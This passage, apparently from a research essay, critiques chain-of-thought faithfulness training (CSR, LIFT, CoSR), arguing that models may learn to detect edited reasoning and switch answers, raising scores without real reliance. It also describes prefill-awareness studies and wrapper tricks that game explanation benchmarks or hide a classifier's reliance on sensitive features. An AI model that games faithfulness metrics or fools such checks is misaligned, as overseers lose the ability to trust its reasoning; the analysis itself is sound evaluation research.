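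The distractors are a harder test for a detector, because text that doesn't belong can look odd even when it is harmless. On HotpotQA, inserting a plausible distractor was also one way the editor could break a chain during training. If the editor did this often, the model must have read distractors closely enough to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how odd the harmless distractors looked compared with the training edits.

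The crayon problem gives the clearest evidence of a model following an edit. When the minus became a plus, the CSR-trained model changed its answer from 12 to 28. The model with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 12. Shihab and colleagues conclude that it completely ignored the final step, but it could have taken its answer from the edited line, which still ended in "= 12". The CSR-trained model's 28 is harder to explain unless that model read the new sign. This is a single example, though, and an answer of 7 would have counted as the same success under COS.

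The paper rates different versions of the editor for "gaming resistance," but bases these ratings only on COS. A model that switched its answer whenever it noticed an edit would have a high COS, so the ratings can't rule out that the trained models do this.

Shihab and colleagues also offer a proof that CSR prevents a model from relying on shortcuts, such as matching a keyword in the question. Under the proof's assumptions, the model's output ends up responding much more strongly to changes in the chain than to changes in the shortcut. Even if those assumptions hold, the result is about sensitivity, and the detector's output also responds strongly when someone changes its chain.

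*Causal Consistency Regularization*, a January 2026 revision of Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), describes COS as measuring how "appropriately" answers change. Judging whether a change is appropriate requires knowing the answer the edited reasoning implies, but neither the loss nor the 2025 definition of COS includes that answer. The revised abstract still describes a penalty for models that keep their original answer after an edit.

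### How LIFT chooses its training examples

CSR's operator swaps usually imply a new answer, although its loss doesn't use that answer. Most of the edits in *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) imply no answer. *LIFT* replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue, and trains it on continuations in which the edit disrupted its reasoning.

The replacements come from a collection of about 250,000 facts and 100,000 arithmetic equations, sorted into 5,000 groups by similarity. For each step, the program finds the most similar group and takes the fact in it that is least like the step. The model then rewrites this fact in the step's style. In the button problem from the previous section, for example, 42 + 14 = 56 might become 105 + 106 = 211, which is true but irrelevant to the number of buttons. Swaroop and colleagues also instruct the model to make the rewritten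 step contradict the original, so some replacements may be false as well as irrelevant.

The model continues from the replaced step to a new answer. Let $a$ be its original answer to the question $X$, $T$ its original chain, and $T'_i$ the chain with step $i$ replaced and everything after it rewritten. The score for the step compares how likely the original answer is after each chain:

$$s_i = \ln \frac{p(a \mid T, X)}{p(a \mid T'_i, X)}$$

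A score of 0 means the original answer is as likely as before. At 0.5 it has become about 1.6 times less likely, and at 8 about 3,000 times less likely. As with CSR's loss, the score depends little or not at all on which answer has become more likely instead.

Swaroop and colleagues keep only continuations that score between 0.5 and 8. They explain that text scoring above 8 is typically incoherent, and that a score below 0.5 typically means the model ignored the replaced step or corrected itself. The filter therefore does not distinguish ignoring the step from correcting it. *RFEval* (2026) does, counting an open self-correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful. LIFT thus discards some of the responses that *RFEval* would count as faithful, and trains the model on cases in which the irrelevant fact misled it.

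Randomness may also have put some examples into the training set. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's text is. For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Swaroop and colleagues generated the original chains at a temperature of 0.5 and the continuations at 1.6. They used the higher setting so that the continuations would go in new directions instead of returning to the original answer. But a temperature that high can change the answer even when nobody has edited the chain. Continuing some unedited chains at 1.6 would have shown how many examples pass the filter because of the temperature.

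### What LIFT trains the model to write

During fine-tuning, the model learns to assign higher probability to the words in its training texts. LIFT weights each part of a text differently. The weight $w$ is the example's score, rescaled to between 0.05 and 1, and $\eta$, set between 0.4 and 3, controls the emphasis on the final answer.

| Part of the training text | Weight |
|---|---|
| Question | 0 |
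| Reasoning up to and including the replaced step | 0 |
| Reasoning after the replaced step | $w$ |
| Final answer | $\eta w$ |

The zeros keep the model from learning to write irrelevant facts itself. Instead, it learns to continue from such a fact as the selected continuations do. The loss also includes a KL divergence term to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, which is the opposite of CSR's purpose in using KL divergence.

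When an example's weight is above a threshold, Swaroop and colleagues end the text with the question's correct answer, rather than the answer the model reached after the edit, to preserve accuracy. This works against the aim of the method. The filter favours continuations that lead away from the original answer, which is often correct, so the model often learns to give the correct answer after reasoning that leads away from it. To do that, it has to get the answer from somewhere other than that reasoning.

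### LIFT's gains and their cost in accuracy

Swaroop and colleagues applied LIFT to Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3, using 1,000 questions for each. They averaged the step scores on GSM8K, SVAMP and StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require combining facts. They also calculated two scores that the training did not use directly. For the static score, they replaced a step and left the later steps unchanged. For the truncation score, they removed a step and everything after it.

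The table gives each score before the arrow for a comparison model and after it for the model trained with LIFT.

| Model and question set | Main score | Static score | Truncation score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90 → 87 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90 → 90 |
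| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87 → 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87 → 86 |

Every score rose, and the results on SVAMP were similar to those on GSM8K. The relative gains on StrategyQA reached 1,722% because the comparison models started close to zero. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, a drop outside their reported margins of error.

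An example from Swaroop and colleagues shows how hard the scores are to interpret. The model reads that happy hardcore is a kind of dance music, that raves are energetic and upbeat, and that funerals are somber and don't usually involve dancing. It must then say whether playing happy hardcore at a funeral would be unusual. The original Qwen3-4B answered "True" after four steps, each with a score of zero. After LIFT, it gave the same answer after three steps, with scores of 2.976, 3.058 and 3.016. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a change from decorative steps to steps that each influence the answer.

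A score of 3 means that the answer "True" became about 20 times less likely, so its probability was at most about 5%. An irrelevant fact is no reason to think that rave music suits a funeral, and the question still contained everything the model needed, so a careful reader would have kept the answer. The scores for the three steps are also almost identical, although one describes the music, another describes funerals and the last draws the conclusion. We would expect this if replacing any step threw the model off, whatever the step had said. One example can't establish that, but this one is poor evidence that the model relied on its reasoning.

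Swaroop and colleagues also varied the weight on the final answer. They trained versions with the full weight, half of it, and none, which leaves only the disrupted reasoning to learn from. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Model | Main score with full, half and no answer weight | Accuracy with full, half and no answer weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.715, 1.862, 2.291 | 40.8, 43.3, 24.1 |
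| Qwen3-8B | 1.330, 1.809, 3.138 | 86.7, 81.7, 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.124, 1.356, 1.398 | 90.0, 85.8, 76.7 |

When the training reward gave no weight to answer correctness, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score more than doubled, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%. Swaroop and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that developers can adjust, choosing higher faithfulness for applications that need transparency. That interpretation holds only if the score measures the same thing at both levels of accuracy.

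The rise has at least two possible explanations. Without the appended answers, the model no longer learns to end derailed reasoning with the correct answer, so it may rely more on its reasoning and answer less accurately because that reasoning has become worse. Alternatively, the training may have made its reasoning fragile, so that almost any disturbance makes the original answer less likely. Many of the original answers were wrong, and wrong answers may be easier to change. Both explanations predict a high score with low accuracy. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the model's answers follow from its reasoning steps.

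### Do LIFT's other two scores answer the charge of circularity?

A model trained on a test's edits may score well only on that test. Swaroop and colleagues reply that the static and truncation scores also rose, though LIFT does not train for either. Both tests differ from the training examples, in which the model had always written a new continuation after the replaced step. The static test keeps the old continuation, and the truncation test inserts no text.

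The static score is weak support because it uses the same kind of irrelevant facts as the training. A model that had learned to go wrong after such a fact could do so whether or not the old steps came after it. Swaroop and colleagues also note that replacing an early step has little effect on this score if the model works out its answer in the last step. Much of the static score may therefore come from replacing the step that contains the answer.

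The rise in the truncation score is more informative. It occurred for all three models on all three question sets, and it can't be a reaction to inserted facts. LIFT is therefore unlikely to have taught the models to respond to only one kind of edit.

But the comparison models may account for part of the difference. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,000 questions paired only with final answers. That could have taught them to answer with less working, which would lower their truncation scores and perhaps the other two. Results for the original models, without either kind of fine-tuning, would show how much of the gap comes from LIFT.

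All three scores measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, but not which answers become more likely instead. A model that loses confidence whenever its chain is damaged or incomplete would therefore do better on all three. The truncation score is also ambiguous, because deleting steps removes both their content and the extra computation they allow.

Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are proxies for faithfulness. They warn that a model trained with LIFT could seem more faithful than it is, and advise against using the method in safety-critical settings without human review or an independent check of faithfulness.

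### Rewarding answers that change after a deletion

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR), which rewards a changed answer more directly. During reinforcement learning, CoSR deletes a randomly chosen reasoning step. The model gets a reward if its answer changes, on the grounds that the step was necessary, and a penalty if its answer stays the same. Because a deletion doesn't imply a particular new answer, any change earns the reward. A model that restores the missing step and reaches the same answer is penalized.

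Basu and Chakraborty tried the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 problems from GSM8K. The average reward was −0.141 with CoSR and −0.343 with either CSR or a reward for correct answers alone. They did not measure how often deleting a step changed the answer after training, so these results don't show that CoSR made the model rely more on its steps. They list this measurement as future work.

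A second version adds what they call a formal guarantee that training preserves the model's dependence on its steps. It requires the average KL divergence between the answers with and without the deleted step to stay above −0.05. A KL divergence is never negative, so every model meets this requirement. During training the value stayed at about 0.0000035, which Basu and Chakraborty point out is well above the limit. But a value that close to zero means that deleting a step barely changed the model's probabilities.

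They acknowledge that a deletion gives a biased result if the model recognises that the chain is incomplete and compensates. They cite consistent results from their step-shuffling experiments as evidence that models don't systematically do this. The models in those experiments had not been trained on CoSR's reward, which a model could earn by recognising an incomplete chain and switching its answer.

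## How a model can tell edited reasoning from its own

A model can learn to switch answers when its reasoning looks edited only if it can tell edited reasoning from its own. Most edits leave a detectable difference. Suppose a bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. To find how many are left, a model writes that 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 30 = 18. The table shows five edits to this reasoning and the signal each one leaves.

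| Edited chain | Signal |
|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = forty-eight. 48 − 30 = 18. | An improbable word |
| 4 × 12 = 58. | A result that contradicts its own equation |
| 4 × 12 = 48. The Amazon rainforest spans several countries. | A jump to another topic |
| Multiplying the number of trays by the quantity of rolls per tray yields a total of 48. | A change of style |
| 4 × 12 = 48. (The model must now answer.) | A chain that stops early |

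Only the second edit changes the number of rolls. CSR's swapped signs also create a contradiction, LIFT's irrelevant facts change the topic abruptly, and CoSR's deletions leave a gap.

### How noticeable the signals are

At every position in a text, a language model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, even if someone else wrote the text. The surprisal of the token that does come next is

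$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the model gives "48" a probability of 0.99 and "forty" a probability of 0.001. The surprisal is then 0.01 for "48" and 6.9 for "forty". Text that the model would rarely or never have produced itself at that point is called off-distribution text.

One improbable token is weak evidence of an edit, because models sample tokens partly at random and sometimes produce an unlikely one. But most of the other edits in the table also raise surprisal, so a model that tracks surprisal could detect many kinds of edit without identifying what is wrong with any of them.

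A model can catch an edit like 4 × 12 = 58 by checking the arithmetic, and reasoning models are good at this kind of check. Von Recum and colleagues had models look for the first mistake in reasoning chains from an existing benchmark. In multistep arithmetic, the reasoning model QwQ-32B found it 90% of the time, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. An experimenter can instead keep the equation true. If the first step becomes 5 × 12 = 60, a model has to go back to the question to see that there were only 4 trays.

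The other three signals vary widely in how easy they are to find. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open reasoning models how someone had changed one step of their chain of thought, then asked them to find the change. On a set of difficult exam questions, the models located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time.

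Some successful detections show which cues a model can use. Kimi K2.5 picked out one paraphrased step because the steps around it all contained the phrase "This means". It noticed a deletion in another chain because the reasoning went from option G straight to option I.

Napa and colleagues also edited a random half of the chains and asked the models whether each one had been edited. Most results were only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and many were statistically indistinguishable from it, even when the second half of the chain was missing. When the researchers inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell below 50%. In early trials, the models were not warned about possible edits and did not comment on them.

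### Prefill awareness

To test a model on edited reasoning, researchers usually prefill its reply, writing the beginning and letting the model continue. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell its own text from text that someone else has inserted or changed. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, measures this ability with questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. These questions have no correct answer and little at stake, so a model that rejects the inserted text isn't correcting a factual mistake or refusing to do something harmful.

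The researchers wrote 1,527 questions and put each to the models in seven different wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these. They then had the model write an argument for the option it did not prefer, and inserted that argument in one of three places:

- **Thinking:** the start of the model's reasoning, breaking off in the middle of a sentence.
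- **Direct answer:** roughly the first 25 words of the reply, also breaking off.
- **Past turn:** a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for a final answer.

They recorded two outcomes, detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They counted the model as resisting if its final choice went against the inserted argument, whether or not it noticed the insertion.

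Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions in its thinking, 35% of those in direct answers and 9% of those in past turns. It never disowned text from an untampered conversation. Wang and colleagues summarise these results as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of tampered cases that the model flags and the share of untampered cases that it correctly leaves alone. For the highest and lowest detection rates, this gives

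$$\frac{0.35 + 1.00}{2} \approx 0.68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.09 + 1.00}{2} \approx 0.55$$

A model that answered "me" every time would score 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 68%. It missed about two thirds of the insertions, but when it answered "not me", it was almost certainly right.

These rates probably understate how well models can detect insertions. The default question allowed no reasoning, and with the most effective prompt Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the insertions in its thinking.

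Detection and resistance often did not occur together. In 25% of the thinking trials, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but claimed to have written everything itself. In another 11%, it flagged the insertion but had still followed it. When a different model reworded the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, while resistance changed little. Resistance depended mostly on whether the inserted argument went against the model's preference.

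A model can resist an edit without recognising it. If it prefers coffee, it may find an argument for tea unconvincing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these two explanations from behaviour alone.

The way researchers insert text can also reveal that it was inserted. In one experiment, they could not write into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they opened a block marked as thinking in its visible reply. Of the explanations Opus 4.5 gave for flagging such insertions, 97% cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible marker. These explanations might not reflect the real cause, but the marker would have been there whatever the inserted text argued. In another experiment, evaluation software had left hidden tags in some messages, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages.

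Inserted text is much harder for a model to detect when it better imitates the model's own writing. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment after giving the model five of its ordinary replies to imitate when it wrote the text to be inserted. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance fell too, but by less. Two perturbation tests that make the same change in meaning could therefore give different change rates if one imitates the model's writing better.

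### Reactions to edits that leave the meaning alone

Edits can change a model's behaviour even when they have no bearing on the problem. When von Recum and colleagues replaced a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, the models' chains became more than 200% longer on average, not counting the inserted text. Inserting random characters into a step made them 73% to 105% longer, depending on the step's position in the chain.

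Two of the nine models account for much of the Wikipedia result. Their chains grew by more than 600%, compared with a median of 158%. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains at least four times as long after every kind of edit, even the addition of a correct step, so its increase may come mostly from being interrupted and restarted. In the other eight models, adding a correct step changed the length by less than 14%, so the irrelevant text probably caused most of their increase.

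The models usually still reached the correct answer, so a change rate would miss most of this reaction. It would capture more of the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered accuracy. Paraphrasing only the first tenth of a chain made four of five models write chains about 60% shorter. The researchers checked by hand that 100 paraphrases had the same meaning as the originals.

A single added word can change how a model responds to an edit. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning a tenth of the way through the model's own. Adding "Wait" after the insertion raised the share of problems that models solved in most of their attempts by 20.5 percentage points. The word makes a model more likely to stop and reconsider, even though it contains no information about the problem.

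Odd text can also make a step seem less important than it is. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote handwritten replacements for their sentences, while replacements the models generated themselves, through a method called resampling, had much larger effects on their decisions.

### Reacting to an edit without reporting it

A model might never mention an edit that affects what it writes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this on 19 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. As each model answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" in the model's answer with another word, such as "canoe" or "hammock", and the model continued from the altered text.

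Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place, and these often attributed it to a typo or a mistake in the user's question. But between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra" before correcting itself to Canberra.

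Surprisal also rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The models with the largest rises were not the ones that remarked on the odd words most often. The rises may be somewhat inflated, because Cetoli compared the eight tokens after each substitution with the average for a whole unaltered answer. The word after "the" is often a noun, which may be harder to predict than the average word even in unaltered text. Cetoli also altered the models' answers rather than their reasoning, and the substitutions were much cruder than a single wrong number.

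An experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B suggests why a model's reactions and reports can differ. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Five models each processed their own answers and the other models' answers, and each had the lowest entropy on its own. The version of Llama trained only to predict text did not show this pattern, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant seems to produce it.

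The researchers then looked for a cause inside Llama and found patterns of activity that tracked how surprising the latest token was. When they strengthened the pattern for high surprise, the model's next predictions became less certain. A surprising token can therefore affect what the model writes next without the model reporting anything.

Llama could also report prefills when asked, but apparently through a different mechanism. In one test, researchers told it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". Llama usually reported correctly that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the prompt with its representation of a prompt to describe haggis. Now that the opening matched the prompt, Llama almost always reported that the text was its own.

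The researchers split the effect of this replacement into two parts. The part in the patterns for surprise and entropy did not change Llama's report, and the remainder changed it as much as the full replacement did. G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama makes the report by comparing the reply with what it had intended to write, and that it makes this comparison only when about to answer the question about prefilling.

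Training can use a signal that the model never reports. CSR rewards a model for changing its answer probabilities, regardless of what it writes about the edit. If the model's internal activity already differs after surprising text, training only has to connect that difference to a change of answer. A developer can't rule this out just because the model's output never mentions editing.

### Detection in models trained on edited reasoning

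No known study has measured whether training with CSR, LIFT or CoSR makes a model better at detecting edits. Napa and colleagues tested models only as their developers had released them and noted that further training might improve detection.

The detection rates for released models don't show how much a habit of switching answers could add to a model's change rate. If a model switched only when it would also flag the edit, a 35% detection rate could add at most 35 points, less than the roughly 63 points that CSR added on GSM8K. But CSR's edits always break the reasoning, which may make them easier to detect than an argument for tea, and a model can react to edits that it would not flag.

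Asking a trained model whether someone had edited its chain would not be enough either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) trained models to recognise replies that someone else had started. The models improved on the question used in training, but not on a differently worded question about tampering. Since even training aimed at reports can have such narrow effects, training that rewards only changed answers could make a model more sensitive to signs of editing without changing its reports.

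Measuring a model's internal response to surprising text before and after training would be more informative, but researchers can do this only with models whose internal activity they can access. Even the simpler behavioural tests are becoming harder for outsiders to run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that users cannot write the beginning of a reply for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. So outside researchers can't repeat the thinking and direct-answer tests on these models.

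## How optimisation separates the score from reliance

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less informative once people start trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of judging scientists by how often others cite them. Citations are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

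The change rate is a proxy for reliance. CSR, LIFT and CoSR turn it, or a close relative of it, into a target.

### Two parts of the change rate

Let $r$ be the share of edited cases in which the answer changes because the model follows the edited step. Let $e$ be the share in which it changes because the text looks edited. Leaving aside random variation and the other causes of a changed answer,

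$$\text{change rate} = r + e$$

The reader and the detector from the pencil example both have a change rate of 80%. Almost all of the reader's rate is $r$, and all of the detector's rate is $e$.

Training that rewards any changed answer gives the same reward for a point of $r$ as for a point of $e$, so the mix depends on which part is easier to raise. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each parameter in proportion to how much the adjustment would improve the score. Suppose that $r$ and $e$ depend on separate parameters and vary smoothly with them. A small training step of size $\eta$ then raises them by about

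$$\Delta r \approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta e \approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla e\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\nabla r\rVert$ is how steeply $r$ rises as the parameters change. If $e$ responds twice as steeply as $r$, it grows four times as fast. A model that starts with $r$ at 20% and $e$ at zero, and keeps to that ratio, reaches a change rate of 80% with $r$ at 32% and $e$ at 48%. Its score has risen by 60 points and its reliance by 12.

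The score also counts a switched answer only once, whether the model switched because it noticed the edit or because it read the steps. If a model already switches in 95% of cases because it notices the edit, learning to read the steps can add at most 5 points to the score.

Whether it is easier for a model to become a detector or a reader probably varies from question to question. If a model can already answer a question directly, it needs only some internal difference after odd text to become a detector. To become a reader, it would have to start taking its answer from reasoning steps it doesn't need. The task loss doesn't reward that change, since a correct answer counts the same however the model gets it. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

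If a model needs its chain to answer, $r$ is probably high before training, so much of the room for raising the score is on questions where the model doesn't need its chain. LIFT raised Mistral-7B's main score by a large amount on StrategyQA, slightly more than on GSM8K, even though the chain had barely helped on StrategyQA before training. The model had answered 72% of StrategyQA questions correctly without a chain and 77% with one, compared with 8% and 50% on GSM8K. Accuracy with a chain also rose on StrategyQA after LIFT, so the model may have begun to use its chain more. Testing the trained model without a chain would have helped to settle this, but Swaroop and colleagues did not do so.

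A model can also rely on its chain in ordinary use and switch its answer when the chain looks odd. Its change rate would then be a poor measure of how much it relies on the chain.

### When raising a proxy stays harmless

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study Goodhart's law with a simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. For the change rate, $G$ corresponds to $r$ and $\xi$ to $e$. The analysis examines how $G$ changes when only the candidates with the highest $M$ are kept from a large hypothetical set, and the selection gets stricter.

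The outcome depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow normal distributions, extreme values are rare. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top candidates weakens very slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If $\xi$ follows a power law, very large discrepancies are much more common, and the candidates with the highest $M$ mostly score that high because of a large $\xi$. In an example where $G$ lies between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the average goal, then lowers it back to its value without selection.

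Strong selection can be counterproductive even when the correlation starts high. For power-law discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, and fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any setting was 56,539.

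Most of these results assume that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent, which $r$ and $e$ can't be if they compete for the same cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For normal distributions, let $a$ be the variance of $G$, $b$ the variance of $\xi$, and $c$ their covariance, which is negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. The average goal among candidates that score above a high threshold $m$ is then approximately

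$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the goal rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of score. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for $a > b$, where the fraction is always positive, but the same calculation works when the discrepancy varies more than the goal. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, the goal rises by only 0.2 points for each extra point of score. If $c$ is −1.5 instead, the fraction is −0.25, so the goal falls as the score rises.

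In another of their examples, large discrepancies occur where the goal is low. As the score rises, the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. So the rarity of extremes doesn't protect the goal if the discrepancy is largest where the goal is lowest. The change rate could have this problem, because a model that ignores its steps has the most cases left in which it could start reacting to edits.

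The change rate can't exceed 100%, so results about unlimited extremes don't carry over directly. But the ceiling creates another problem, because among models with a change rate of 90%, each extra point of $e$ means one point less of $r$, with no change in the score. Training can also produce a reaction to edits that no model had at the start, rather than only selecting from existing candidates.

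Comparing change rates is fairly safe for models that haven't been trained on the test, if they differ mainly in how much they use their reasoning steps. It becomes riskier when training makes the models differ mainly in how they react to edits.

### Raising a score without changing the explanations

The clearest demonstration comes from an older kind of test, which removes words from a classifier's input. For example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might highlight a few words to explain its label. To test whether those words drove the prediction, researchers remove words and score the explanation by how the classifier's confidence changes. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how to raise two such scores from the ERASER benchmark without improving the explanations.

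Let $x$ be the text, $\hat{e}$ the highlighted words, $x \setminus \hat{e}$ the remaining words, and $\hat{y}$ the label that the classifier predicts for the full text. If $f$ is the classifier's confidence in that label, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus \hat{e})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}) - f(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency is high if the classifier stays confident when it sees only those words. In one example, the classifier is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The highest possible score for this review is 0.7, which would require confidence to fall to zero without those words.

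A few isolated words do not look like a film review, and neither does a review with its key words missing. Hsia and colleagues trained a second program, the case detector, to recognise which kind of input it had received. With two labels, there are five cases: the full text, the highlighted words for either label, and the remaining words for either label. They trained the detector on the original texts and the two fragments of each.

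They then put a wrapper around the classifier that acts on the detector's verdict:

- **Full text:** pass it to the original classifier and return its prediction.
- **Highlighted words for a label:** report a confidence of 1 in that label.
- **Remaining words for a label:** report a confidence of 0 in that label and 1 in another.

When the detector recognises a full text correctly, the prediction and the highlighted words are the same as before. Only the answers to the test inputs change. The table shows the results for film reviews, using four ways of choosing the top 10% of words to highlight. The last method picks words at random.

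| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness before | With wrapper | Sufficiency before | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it labels full reviews, was 92.4 in every row, with or without the wrapper. Randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than any real method reached without it. Anyone choosing a method by comprehensiveness would therefore have preferred an explanation unrelated to the classifier.

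The wrapper worked without a highly accurate case detector. The detector identified 85% to 94% of cases correctly on film reviews and 78% to 89% on questions about medical trials, where the wrapper still raised comprehensiveness from at most 0.16 to at least 0.61. On two other datasets, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook a full text for a fragment.

Hsia and colleagues also raised scores on EVAL-X, which evaluates highlighted words with a separate model. That model is trained on texts with random words missing, so fragments are less unfamiliar to it. They highlighted the words most typical of the label the classifier had predicted. Given 10 highlighted words, the separate model labelled 83.7% of reviews correctly. Given 100, it labelled about 92% correctly, which matched the classifier's accuracy on full reviews. The highlighted words encoded the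 classifier's answer but didn't show how the classifier had reached it.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) used a wrapper for the opposite purpose, to hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature. LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's importance from a classifier's outputs on altered inputs. The wrapper made the classifier behave differently on those inputs, so the two methods no longer ranked the sensitive feature first. Test inputs that look different from ordinary ones can therefore make reliance seem lower than it is, as well as higher. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for defences.

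### From removed words to edited reasoning

Each part of the wrapper has a possible counterpart in a language model that has learned to react to edits.

| Hsia and colleagues' wrapper | A model trained on edited reasoning |
|---|---|
| Full review | The question with the model's own chain |
| Review with highlighted words removed | The question with an edited or shortened chain |
| Case detector | Internal activity that differs after odd text |
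| Original classifier, used on full reviews | The model's usual way of answering, which may bypass the chain |
| Confidence of 0 in the predicted label | A lower probability for the original answer |
| High comprehensiveness | A high change rate, COS or LIFT score |
| Unchanged F1 | Unchanged accuracy when nobody edits the chain |

The comparison is limited because Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper on purpose, with hand-written rules. A language model would have to learn the same behaviour by gradient descent while a task loss also rewarded it for correct answers.

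They also told the case detector which inputs were fragments. A language model gets no such labels, but CSR's loss provides something close to them, because one term covers the model's own chain and another covers how the answer differs after an edit. Any feature that distinguishes the original chain from the edited one helps satisfy both terms.

The task loss discourages false alarms, because models make arithmetic mistakes of their own, and one that switched its answer after every mistake could lose accuracy on unedited chains. The drop in accuracy is small if such mistakes are rare or already lead to wrong answers. Edits to reasoning can also be much harder to spot than missing words. A chain with one changed number may look ordinary, unlike a review cut to a tenth of its words.

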